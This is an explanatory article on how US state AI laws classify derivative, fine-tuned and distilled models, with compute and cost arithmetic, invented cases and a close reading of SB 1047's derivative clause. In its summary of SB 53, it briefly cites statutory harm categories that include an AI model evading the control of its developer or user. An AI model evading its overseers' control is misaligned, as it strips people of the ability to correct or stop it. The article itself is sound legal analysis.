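# Derivative and fine-tuned models in US state AI legislation

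## The laws, the ways of building on another model, and four cases

In US state legislation on artificial intelligence (AI), a derivative model is one that a firm makes from a model another firm trained. The best-known method is fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on new examples. Derivatives are common because most firms cannot afford to train a large general-purpose model from scratch, while adapting one may cost a few thousand dollars.

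Several state laws and bills put duties on the "developer" of an AI model or system. Depending on the law, a developer must publish safety documents, report dangerous incidents or give its customers the information they need to use the product properly. When one firm trains a model and another changes it, these duties may fall on the first firm (the original developer), the second (the modifier), both or neither. Colorado's laws also use the term "deployer" for a person or firm that uses an AI system in its own business.

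Most of the state legislation on derivative and fine-tuned models is in five measures: California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed; California's SB 53; New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act; Colorado's AI Act of 2024; and the 2026 statute that replaced it.

### Weights, and what it means to change a model

A trained model is, in practice, a file of numbers called weights. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. During training, a program gives the model an example, measures how far the model's output is from the desired one, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that would reduce the error. It repeats this a very large number of times. The weights then stay fixed until somebody trains the model again.

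Anyone who has the file can run the model and train it further. Some original developers publish the file, which makes the model open-weight. Others keep it on their own servers and sell access to what the industry calls a closed model. The models that matter most here are foundation models, which SB 53 defines as models trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks.

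The simplest way to build on another developer's model is to use it through an interface. A firm's software sends text to the developer's servers and receives text back. The model's weights do not change, and the firm never sees them.

A firm can also build on a model without changing its weights. It can write instructions that accompany every request, supply company documents for the model to draw on, or connect the model to a database and a scoring screen. These additions can turn a general assistant into a tool that screens loan applications, which a customer might reasonably consider a new product.

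Fine-tuning changes the weights, and firms do it in two quite different ways. A firm that downloads an open-weight model runs the training on computers it owns or rents, and ends up with a new file. A firm that wants to tune a closed model uploads its examples to the provider's paid service. The provider runs the training on its own machines and typically gives the customer access to the tuned version but not the weights. Because the customer chooses the data and the purpose while the provider does the computing and stores the result, it is not obvious which of them "trained" the tuned model. A common way to save resources complicates matters slightly further. The modifier freezes the original weights and trains only a small set of additional ones, which the computer combines with the originals whenever the model runs.

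Reinforcement learning also adjusts a model's weights. The model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring process grades them (using a test that a computer program must pass, for example, or a human rater's preference), and the training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Because generating these attempts takes computing power, reinforcement learning can use far more of it than a short round of fine-tuning on ready-made examples. Engineers often treat reinforcement learning as a kind of fine-tuning, but SB 53 lists the two separately.

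Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The modifier sends the stronger model many questions and uses its answers as training examples for a different model, which is often smaller and may have a different internal design. The new model picks up some of the old one's abilities and habits without copying its weights, so whether it counts as a derivative depends on whether the law defines the word by copied weights or by inherited behavior.

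### Two families of law

SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act all aim to prevent catastrophe, and all apply based on the scale of a model's training. SB 53 covers frontier models, which are foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. An operation is a single calculation on two numbers. A person who has trained or begun to train a frontier model is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

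SB 53 is meant to prevent catastrophic risks, which it defines as foreseeable and material risks that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or an act such as murder, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

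Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and must comply with it. Every frontier developer, large or not, must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. A developer can therefore owe a new transparency report for modifying its own model. New York's final text is close to California's. The notable differences, according to the law firm Davis Polk, are New York's shorter deadline of 72 hours for incident reports, its grant of rulemaking power to a state agency, and its lack of whistleblower protections. SB 1047 would have gone further than either. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the bill would have required developers to build in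 a full shutdown capability, put safety protocols in place before training, and undergo an annual outside audit.

Colorado's laws instead apply when someone uses an automated system in a consequential decision, which is a decision about a person's access to jobs, education, housing, credit, insurance, health care or similar goods. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the current statute covers technology that processes personal data and produces predictions, rankings, scores or other output, when someone uses that output to materially influence such a decision. The statute calls this covered ADMT, short for automated decision-making technology. It sets no compute threshold, so a small scoring program can be covered ADMT. Even a very large model is outside the law if a business uses it only to draft advertisements.

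Colorado requires a developer to give deployers documentation on a system's intended uses, categories of training data, known limitations and the proper way to conduct human review. A deployer must notify the people it makes decisions about. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the system played, and that person can ask for a human to reconsider. The 2024 act was meant to prevent algorithmic discrimination and had extensive risk-management and impact-assessment requirements. The legislature dropped those requirements in 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*.

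In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, California's governor objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in high-risk settings or made critical decisions, and that it applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them (Newsom, 2024). He also warned that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which keeps a compute threshold but attaches much lighter duties to it. The legislature conceded part of his point by finding in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may call for more legislation.

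A modified model can fall under both kinds of law at once. If a firm tunes a frontier model to sort job applications, California's and New York's statutes concern whoever trained the model, and Colorado's concerns whoever made it a hiring tool, which may well be a different firm.

### Where each law stands

| Measure | Trigger | Signature or veto | Start of duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Compute and cost of training | Veto, 29 September 2024 | Never |
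| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 training operations | Signature, 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 training operations | Signature, 19 December 2025; amendment, 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado SB 24-205 (the 2024 act) | "High-risk" AI systems | Signature, 2024; replacement, 14 May 2026 | Never: postponed to 30 June 2026, then replaced |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (the 2026 act) | Material influence on a consequential decision | Signature, 14 May 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

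In December 2026, then, SB 53 is the only one of the five in operation, and two more are due to start within weeks.

Commentary from 2025 on New York's RAISE Act describes a test that has since been replaced. The governor signed the act on the condition that lawmakers pass agreed changes, known in New York as a chapter amendment. The law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that this amendment introduced the present compute and revenue thresholds. Before the amendment, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that the bill applied to developers who had spent at least $100 million on compute.

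Colorado's legislature lists 14 May 2026 as the effective date of SB 26-189, but the developer's duties begin on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine cautioned in May that a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay that start. The 2024 act that SB 26-189 replaced had been due to take effect on 30 June 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*), about six weeks after the new law's effective date.

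Illinois has since joined California and New York in regulating frontier models. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and that the law draws heavily on the two earlier statutes but is the first to require independent audits of frontier models. It too takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### Federal preemption

Federal law can displace state law, which lawyers call preemption, but as of early December 2026 Congress has passed no statute that displaces these state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) traces a year of attempts by other means. Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on 11 December 2025, directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible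 for certain federal broadband funds. A White House framework of 20 March 2026 recommended a "minimally burdensome national standard" to Congress. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be preempted wherever it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, answered that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, went to House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It targets the frontier laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and describes a clause that preserves state rules on deployers and users. Trahan has since called for "floor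 preemption", which would let more protective state laws stand, and Democrats take control of the House in January. Even if the bill became law, firms would have to classify their modified models, because its definition of a frontier model also counts the computing operations in "any subsequent substantial modification".

### Five questions for classifying a modified model

The statutes use different definitions, but a classifier needs much the same facts for all of them. It helps to collect those facts in a fixed order.

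1. What did someone change? The answer may be the weights, the instructions and software around them, or nothing at all. In distillation it is a new model whose training drew on the old one's outputs. If the weights are the same as before, the change has added no training compute, though the use of the system may still matter in Colorado.

2. Who changed it? This is plain when a modifier downloads the weights and trains them itself. It takes more care when a customer has ordered the training and a provider has carried it out. Corporate structure belongs here as well, since SB 53 adds an affiliate's revenue to the developer's own.

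3. At what scale? The classifier needs the operations that went into the original training and, separately, the operations that went into the modification. A modifier knows its own figure, or can work it out, but may have to rely on the original developer or on outside estimates for the other. SB 1047 would also have made the cost of the work relevant.

4. For what use? California's and New York's frontier laws give this little weight in deciding who is a developer. In Colorado it is central, and the evidence is likely to be in contracts, manuals and sales material as much as in the model.

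5. Who received the result? A modifier may keep the model for its own business, sell it or publish it. Under SB 53, to deploy a frontier model is to make it available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Colorado uses the word differently: a deployer there is the business that puts the system to work on its own decisions.

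### Four invented cases

Assume that each of the following firms does business in California, New York and Colorado.

In Case 1, the employer is a company with 45 employees that wants help sorting job applications. It pays the provider of a closed model to fine-tune that model on the company's past hiring records, through the provider's own service. The training runs on the provider's computers, and the provider keeps the weights. The company then uses the tuned model to rank applicants.

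In case 2, a consultancy downloads an open-weight model that its original developer trained with 3×10^26 operations. The consultancy spends $20,000 fine-tuning the model and sells the result.

In case 3, a software company with $300 million in annual revenue downloads an open-weight model whose original training took 8×10^25 operations, then adds 5×10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. Each figure is below 10^26, but the total is 1.3×10^26.

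In case 4, a start-up collects a large body of outputs from another firm's frontier model and spends $8 million training its own smaller model on them. It never has access to the frontier model's weights.

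## Measuring the computing power and cost of a modification

California's and New York's frontier laws apply when the total number of training operations exceeds a threshold, and SB 1047 would have added a cost threshold. A downloaded model does not always come with either number, so a modifier may have to work them out from a data set and a cloud bill. The arithmetic is simple, and for ordinary fine-tuning the modifier's own contribution is so far below every threshold that a rough estimate is enough. Precision can matter a great deal, but only for a few very large modifications.

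### Six operations per weight per token

The usual rule of thumb for training compute is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A parameter here is a weight, and a token is a short piece of text, on average somewhat less than an English word. *Estimation*, the documentation for the research institute Epoch AI's database of AI models, explains the factor of 6. When a model processes a token, each weight is used in 2 operations, one multiplication and one addition. The training program then works backward through the model to find how much each weight contributed to the error, which takes about twice as many operations, or 4, for a total of 6. Repeated passes count each time, so a modifier who trains on the same billion tokens three times has used 3 billion training tokens.

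By this rule, fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters on 1 billion tokens, roughly the text of several thousand books, takes 6 × 70 billion × 1 billion, or about 4×10^20, operations. SB 1047's threshold for fine-tuning was 3×10^25 operations, about 70,000 times as many. Reaching it with this model would take about 70 trillion tokens.

The other, hardware-based method multiplies the hours of chip time by the chip's peak speed and by its utilization, the share of peak speed that the training achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, and Epoch AI puts typical utilization in large training runs at 30–50%. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommend assuming 30% for large language models. Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can, because utilization is usually a guess. But the hardware method suits a modifier who has kept the invoices,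 and setting utilization at 100% gives an upper limit on the computing power used.

### What makes the count uncertain

The rule of thumb works for plain fine-tuning on existing text. For other methods it is off, slightly in some cases and by a factor of thirty in others.

Computing power is hardest to count for reinforcement learning. The model first generates attempts, at about 2 operations per weight per token, and then trains on them, at 6. If it trains once on everything it generates, the total is 8, and the rule of 6 operations per weight per token gives a figure that is a quarter too low. Many programs discard most of the attempts. If the model generates ten tokens for every one used in training, the total is 26 operations per weight for each training token, 20 of them for generation.

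Freezing the original weights and training a small added set reduces computing by only about a third, though it saves a large amount of memory. About half of the backward pass carries the error signal through the model, and the modifier still has to do that part. The other half calculates the change to each weight, and freezing removes nearly all of it. The total drops from about 6 operations per parameter per token to about 4, so the example above takes 2.8×10^20 operations instead of 4.2×10^20.

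A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its parameters into groups, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Epoch AI counts only the active parameters. Suppose a model has 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens takes about 2×10^20 operations. A modifier who counted all 1 trillion parameters would report 6×10^21, about 31 times too many.

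The definitions in SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act set totals without a method of counting. The advice in Kilpatrick's *California Enacts the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53)*, a law firm's alert to clients, is to reconstruct the compute both for the initial training and for everything after it, but the definitions leave several gaps:

- Whether the text a model writes during reinforcement learning counts. The more natural reading is that it does, since the writing is a step in the training and serves no other purpose. SB 1047 is harder to read this way, because it defined fine-tuning as adjusting weights by exposing the model to "additional data".
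- Whether failed runs count. A modifier may try twenty settings and release one result. A law about the compute used to train a model seems to concern the run that produced that model, but the other nineteen did help to choose it.
- Whether synthetic data counts, meaning training text that another model wrote. Somebody spent operations on producing it, often on another company's servers.
- What one operation is. Chips can multiply and add in a single step, and Epoch AI counts that step as two operations to match the way manufacturers state chip speeds. A developer who counted it as one would halve the total.

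New York gives a state agency rulemaking power, which might offer a way to settle some of these questions. In the meantime, a modifier can calculate the total with and without each disputed item. If every total falls on the same side of the threshold, the disputed items don't affect the result.

### How much computing now follows the initial run

Developers' disclosures show how quickly the later stages of training have grown. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that training its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours, of which only 5,000, or 0.2%, came after the initial training and an extension to longer texts. It reported in *Nature* in 2025 that R1, the reasoning model it built on V3's base, took a further 147,000 chip-hours (about 5% of V3's total), including 5,000 for creating training data. In July 2025 xAI said the reinforcement learning behind Grok 4 was on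 the scale of the initial training, though its announcement gave no operation count.

In each of these examples, a company was building on its own model. The examples are still a reason not to treat everything after the initial training run as negligible. Case 3, in which reinforcement learning makes up 38% of the combined total, would have seemed implausible in 2024.

### Converting operations to dollars

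SB 1047's cost test used the developer's reasonable assessment of the "average market price of cloud compute" at the start of fine-tuning, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI laws. A firm that owned its chips or had negotiated a discount would therefore still have used the market price. The test would have excluded salaries and the price of data.

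The H100, an Nvidia chip that many cloud companies rent out by the hour, has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second on the 16-bit numbers common in training. At 40% utilization it performs about 1.4×10^18 operations an hour. If an hour costs $2, a dollar buys about 7×10^17 operations.

Two dollars an hour is now a fairly low price for renting an H100. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the price at $2.95 on 28 November. Six weeks earlier, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported $2.74 for completed rentals and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, last updated October 2026) gave the price of prepaid blocks of H100 time on Amazon's cloud service as $5.97 an hour. The table shows how each price changes the conversion at 40% utilization.

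| Price per H100-hour | $10 million buys | Cost of 3×10^25 operations | Cost of 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 (round figure) | 7.1×10^24 | $42 million | $140 million |
| $2.74 (completed rentals, October 2026) | 5.2×10^24 | $58 million | $192 million |
| $2.95 (implied price, November 2026) | 4.8×10^24 | $62 million | $207 million |
| $3.53 (advertised median, October 2026) | 4.0×10^24 | $74 million | $248 million |
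| $5.97 (Amazon, prepaid) | 2.4×10^24 | $126 million | $419 million |

At 30% utilization, each cost in the table rises by a third, and at 50% it falls by a fifth. Costs also depend on the chip. EconoTimes gave a price of $9.52 an hour for Nvidia's newer B200, which is more than three times the price of the H100 but only a little over twice as fast at the same precision. On B200s, 3×10^25 operations would cost about $88 million.

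At all of these prices, a fine-tune of 3×10^25 operations costs far more than the $10 million threshold that SB 1047 paired with it. An H100 would have to rent for less than about 47 cents an hour for the fine-tune to cost less than $10 million. The bill's two thresholds for original training, 10^26 operations and more than $100 million, were closer to each other. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year H100 contracts cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026. At the October price and 50% utilization, 10^26 operations cost about $95 million, so a developer with those assumptions could have argued that its model was not covered. At the March price, the same number of operations cost about $132 million.

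The bill's definitions don't specify which price counts as the average. A defensible choice would have been an index such as the one described in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, which is a weighted mean of prices from cloud companies, marketplaces and contract surveys. Anyone making such an estimate should record the date and source of the price, because prices change. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) described chip rental prices as climbing over the year, while The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden surplus of supply.

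### Finding the original model's compute

The best source for the original model's figure is its developer. Some developers publish a total, and others publish the parameter and token counts needed to estimate it. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3.1, for instance, gave 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion training tokens for the largest version. Applying the rule of thumb to those numbers gives 3.8×10^25 operations, the same total that Meta reported.

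If the developer has published nothing, a reader can next check Epoch AI's free database, which covers more than 3,700 models. Epoch AI records fine-tuning compute in a separate column, so a reader who wants a cumulative total has to check both figures and avoid counting any compute twice. It also grades its confidence in each entry. At the top grade, Epoch AI is 90% sure that the true value lies within a factor of 3 of the estimate. The factor is 10 at the middle grade and 31 at the lowest. For a top-grade entry of 8×10^25, the range is therefore 2.7×10^25 to 2.4×10^26, although the error is likely to be small if the developer reported the number itself.

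When a developer discloses almost nothing about a model, Epoch AI sometimes estimates the model's training compute by comparing its test scores with those of models whose compute is known. This method is weak for distilled models in particular. A small model trained on a stronger model's answers may score well above what its own training compute would suggest, which makes the estimate too high.

The transparency reports that SB 53 requires can also hint at whether a model's training compute exceeds 10^26 operations. Kilpatrick's list of the required contents does not include training compute, but a report that cites SB 53 suggests that the developer believes its model is above that threshold. The lack of a report is only weak evidence that a model is below it, especially for older models.

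If the number remains unknown, the modifier should ask the original developer in writing and record the answer or the lack of one. It can then estimate a low and a high figure, add its own operations to each, and see whether the classification changes. If the two totals fall on either side of 10^26, it is prudent to plan for the higher one, since preparing unnecessary documents does less harm than missing a duty.

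### The four cases in numbers

The estimates below use $2.95 an hour and 40% utilization.

| Case | Operations in the modification | Market cost of that compute | Total with the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Employer tunes a closed model | 4×10^19 to 4×10^20 | $75 to $750 | Unknown, but practically the original's own total |
| 2. Consultancy tunes an open-weight model | About 10^22 | $20,000 | 3×10^26 |
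| 3. Software company adds reinforcement learning | 5×10^25 | About $104 million | 1.3×10^26 |
| 4. Start-up distills a frontier model | About 4×10^24 | $8 million | No weights carried over |

Case 1 assumes that the employer has 10,000 past applications of 2,000 tokens each and that the provider trains on them three times, for a total of 60 million training tokens. The provider has not said how large its model is, so the table covers a range from 100 billion to 1 trillion active parameters. Even if the compute estimate were too low by a factor of a thousand, the modification would still be well below 3×10^25 operations. The employer's bill will probably be higher than the raw cost of the compute.

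The consultancy in case 2 adds about one part in 30,000 to the computing power used to train a model that was already at three times the 10^26 threshold. No plausible correction to the consultancy's own figure would noticeably change the total.

In case 4 the start-up's $8 million buys about 4×10^24 operations, or 5.7×10^24 at the old price of $2. Counting the synthetic data hardly changes this. If the frontier model has 200 billion active parameters and generated 100 billion tokens for the start-up, that took about 4×10^22 operations, or 1% of the training. The new model could pass 10^26 only if the law also counted the operations used to train the frontier model.

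Case 3 is the one where the counting method can decide the result. The company's reinforcement learning would cost about a third of its annual revenue at market prices, and probably more, because chips tend to run well below 40% utilization while a model is generating text. Suppose its 5×10^25 operations include generating text. If that made up 60% or more of them and a regulator excluded it, the combined total would no longer exceed 10^26. Generation reaches that share when the model produces about four and a half tokens for each one it trains on, which is quite possible in a program that discards most attempts. The company should therefore log generation and training operations separately from the first day, since it may be unable to reconstruct the split afterward.

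## SB 1047: covered models, derivatives and the fine-tuning threshold

SB 1047 is the only one of the five measures with a separate compute threshold for modifiers. A firm that fine-tuned a covered model past that threshold would have become a developer, with all of a developer's duties. A firm that stayed below it would have had none of those duties, and the original developer would have been responsible for some of the risks of the modified copy. The bill was vetoed, but its text is still worth examining, partly because one clause, read literally, excludes nearly all the fine-tuned models that its drafters presumably wanted to include.

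### The final text as a procedure

The enrolled text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) is the version that both houses passed and sent to the governor. A classifier can apply it in four steps.

1. Start with the original model. It was a covered model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. It had to pass both tests.
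2. Check whether the new model is a copy of the covered model, changed or unchanged. A model with weights of its own goes back to step 1 and stands or falls on its own numbers.
3. If somebody fine-tuned the copy, compare that work with a second pair of thresholds: at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. Fine-tuning that meets both creates a new covered model, and whoever did it is the developer.
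4. If the fine-tuning falls short, or there was none, look for the copy on the bill's list of covered model derivatives. The original developer has duties concerning the models on that list. The modifier has none.

The list has four entries:

- an unmodified copy of a covered model
- a copy with post-training modifications "unrelated to fine-tuning"
- a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3×10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million
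- a copy combined with other software

*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 18 June 2024, describes a loophole in an earlier draft of SB 1047. The draft exempted derivatives from most requirements and counted unmodified copies as derivatives. A company could have trained a model, copied it to other machines and claimed the exemption for the copy. The committee's amendments closed the loophole by making developers responsible for both covered models and derivatives.

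A "developer" is a person who performs the "initial training" of a covered model, either from scratch or by fine-tuning an existing covered model or derivative beyond the second pair of thresholds. "Fine-tuning" covers only changes to the weights through additional data. "Post-training modification" more broadly covers any means of changing a model's capabilities, including fine-tuning, giving the model tools or data, removing its safeguards, and building it into other software. A firm could therefore make a model far more dangerous by connecting it to new tools and still not become a developer, because only fine-tuning counts toward the modifier's threshold.

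Under SB 1047, a new covered model can come from fine-tuning "a covered model", but the definition of a developer also mentions fine-tuning a derivative. The wider wording has to be right, because a downloaded, unmodified copy of a covered model is itself a derivative. Under the narrower wording, no outsider could ever have created a new covered model by fine-tuning.

A modifier also had to reach the threshold through its own fine-tuning. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that earlier fine-tuning did not count because open-weight models may come with an unknown amount of it. Suppose one firm fine-tunes a covered model with 2×10^25 operations and publishes the result, and a second firm adds another 2×10^25. Neither firm would be a developer under the bill. Calvin expected the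 common law to stop firms from splitting a job on purpose. The bill also addressed such splitting, since its definition of a "person" included a group of persons "acting in concert".

### How the threshold changed during 2024

The dates below are those of the printed versions in LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024).

| Version of the bill | What made a modified model the modifier's own |
|---|---|
| 20 March | No stated amount of fine-tuning |
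| 5 June | Fine-tuning with more than 25% of the original training compute |
| 20 June | Fine-tuning with 3×10^25 operations |
| 19 August | Fine-tuning with 3×10^25 operations, costing more than $10 million |

The March draft of SB 1047 set no clear limit on the original developer's responsibility for derivative models. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a developer that could not rule out hazardous capabilities had to guard against harmful derivatives before release. It also had to place "reasonable requirements" on the people who made derivatives. The draft did not exclude cases where somebody used a published model as the starting point for a much larger training run. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the blogger thezvi considered this the biggest flaw of the early bill, because the original developer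 might have been liable for what was in effect an unrelated model.

The 25% rule of 5 June dealt with that case, but to apply it, modifiers had to know how much compute the original developer had used. The same amendments therefore required developers who made fine-tuning possible to give modifiers the information they needed to calculate the limit. For the model in case 2, which used 3×10^26 operations, the limit would have been 7.5×10^25.

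Two weeks later a fixed threshold of 3×10^25 operations replaced the percentage. This was simpler for modifiers, who could now compare the compute they used directly with the threshold. It also meant that the threshold would shrink relative to the original training run as models grew. 3×10^25 is 30% of a training run of 10^26 operations but 3% of a run ten times as large.

The Assembly committee described responsibility as passing to the modifier at the threshold, which left the original developer to guarantee safety against fine-tuning with nearly a third of the compute used to train a 10^26-operation model. "It is not clear that this is possible," the committee wrote. It compared a leaked and possibly unreliable figure for GPT-4's training, 13 trillion tokens, with OpenAI's guidance that 50 to 100 examples were enough to begin changing a model's behavior. The committee put those examples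 at roughly 200,000 tokens, about one 65-millionth of the GPT-4 figure. Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior long before it becomes expensive, so the threshold did not mark the point at which a modified model became dangerous.

The committee responded by letting a state body revise the operation counts. The final bill gave this task to the Government Operations Agency and required it to issue updated figures by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, with the approval of a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The agency would have had to consider the compute used for models that were reasonably likely to cause critical harm, comparable federal thresholds, and comments from industry, academics, the open-source community and government. The original figures would have stayed in force until the agency adopted new ones.

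The August amendments added the $10 million floor, which the agency had no power to change. Calvin presented it as a permanent protection for open-source developers, who would never have duties under the bill if they spent less than that on fine-tuning. In *Guide to SB 1047*, thezvi presumed at the time that 3×10^25 operations would cost less than $10 million by January 2027, in which case lowering the operation count would have achieved nothing. Prices have not fallen nearly that far. At the late-November H100 price, that many operations still cost about $62 million. At that price, the agency could have cut the count to about 5×10^24 before the dollar floor made further cuts ineffective.

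### The gap in the clause on fine-tuned copies

The clause on fine-tuned copies applies only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. At the same H100 price, it covers jobs costing roughly $10 million to $62 million. Very few developers spend that much on fine-tuning, and even a $2 million job falls outside the clause.

The enrolled text has the same two conditions in both the clause for the years before 2027 and its replacement for later years, so this is not a copying error in an unofficial version. The plain-text copy at AGORA matches the enrolled text.

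The amendments suggest how it happened. In the Assembly committee's June text, the clause on fine-tuned derivatives had an operation count but no dollar figure. The law firm Foley (2024) described the 3 July version similarly, as covering copies fine-tuned with less than 3×10^25 operations. In August the drafters added the $10 million condition to the definitions of both a covered model and a derivative. In the definition of a covered model, the condition frees small modifiers from a developer's duties, as Calvin described. In the definition of a derivative, it frees the original developer from responsibility for small modifications, which Calvin's overview does not mention as an aim.

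The wording also fits badly in the second place it appears. The cost is to be "reasonably assessed by the developer" when fine-tuning starts. A modifier about to become a developer can assess it because it has the cloud bill. Below the threshold, the only developer is the original one, which would have to estimate a stranger's spending and may not know that the fine-tuning took place.

A cheaply fine-tuned model might still count as a derivative under another entry on the list. The entry for unmodified copies plainly does not apply. The entry for modifications "unrelated to fine-tuning" does not apply either if the modifier only fine-tuned the model, though it might if the modifier also gave the model tools. The entry for copies combined with other software fits better, because the bill itself calls a fine-tuned model "a copy of a covered model" and most commercial products combine a model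 with other software. On this reading, a fine-tuned model is a derivative when it is inside a customer-service program, whatever the fine-tuning cost, but not when the same weights are in a file on their own. It is hard to see why a legislature would want that distinction. The reading also makes the limits in the fine-tuning clause pointless for any model that is part of a larger product.

The gap between the two definitions disappears if the words about cost describe the threshold instead of the fine-tuning. "Not exceeding" would then apply to the whole phrase, an amount of 3×10^25 operations that costs more than $10 million, and every fine-tune that falls short of creating a new covered model would be a derivative. This reading is strained, but a court would probably have preferred it, because it gives a sensible result and the bill told courts to construe its provisions liberally to achieve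 its purposes. An original developer facing a large penalty could still have argued, with some force, that the literal words did not cover a cheap fine-tune.

Commentators at the time gave several different accounts of the clause:

| Source | Fine-tuned copies that count as derivatives |
|---|---|
| Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) | No more than 3×10^25 operations, costing over $10 million |
| Inside Global Tech, a blog of the law firm Covington | At least 3×10^25 operations, worth over $10 million |
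| Pillsbury (2024) | Any fine-tuned covered model |
| Gibson Dunn's *Regulating the Future* (2024) | Copies in general, modified or not |
| *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, from the bill's sponsors | Any copy or modified version |

Davis Wright Tremaine reproduced the words accurately but did not comment on their effect. It also omitted copies combined with other software from its list, the entry most likely to fill the gap. Covington's version reverses "not exceeding" and would make a fine-tuned derivative the same thing as a new covered model. The other three give the result the drafters probably intended. A reader who relies on any one of these summaries could easily miss the problem.

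The gap's effect is limited because several of the original developer's duties did not depend on the word "derivative". The developer had to test for the risks of post-training modifications, which include fine-tuning at any price. It also had to take reasonable care that the covered model itself did not "materially enable" a critical harm. If a criminal could turn a published model into a weapon-design assistant for $20,000, the state could have argued that the original model enabled the harm, even if the altered copy was not a derivative.

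### Duties that end with control, and duties that do not

SB 1047 addressed "critical harms": mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from crimes that a model commits with limited human oversight; and other harms of comparable gravity. Some of the original developer's duties to prevent these harms applied only to derivatives "controlled by the developer", while others had no such limit.

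| Original developer's duty | Derivatives within it |
|---|---|
| Protect against theft, misuse and unsafe modification | Those it controls |
| Be able to carry out a full shutdown | Those it controls |
| Report safety incidents within 72 hours | Those it controls |
| Test for unreasonable risk of critical harm | All |
| Take reasonable care to provide appropriate safeguards | All |
| Take reasonable care to make a model's harmful actions traceable to it | All |
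| Refrain from use or release at an unreasonable risk of critical harm | All |

The bill did not define control. In the clearest example, from the sponsors' summary, a developer that has published a model's weights does not control copies in other people's hands and need not be able to shut them down. A provider that fine-tunes a model for a customer but keeps it on its own servers most likely does control that copy, because the provider can shut it down, even though the customer chose the data.

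For an open-weight developer, the duties that were not limited to models under its control applied mainly before release. The developer could not recall the weights afterward, so it had to consider in advance what other people might do with them. Before training began, it had to write a safety protocol that described in detail how its tests would assess post-training modifications. The protocol also had to address the possibility that somebody would use the model to create another covered model. Before release, the developer had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

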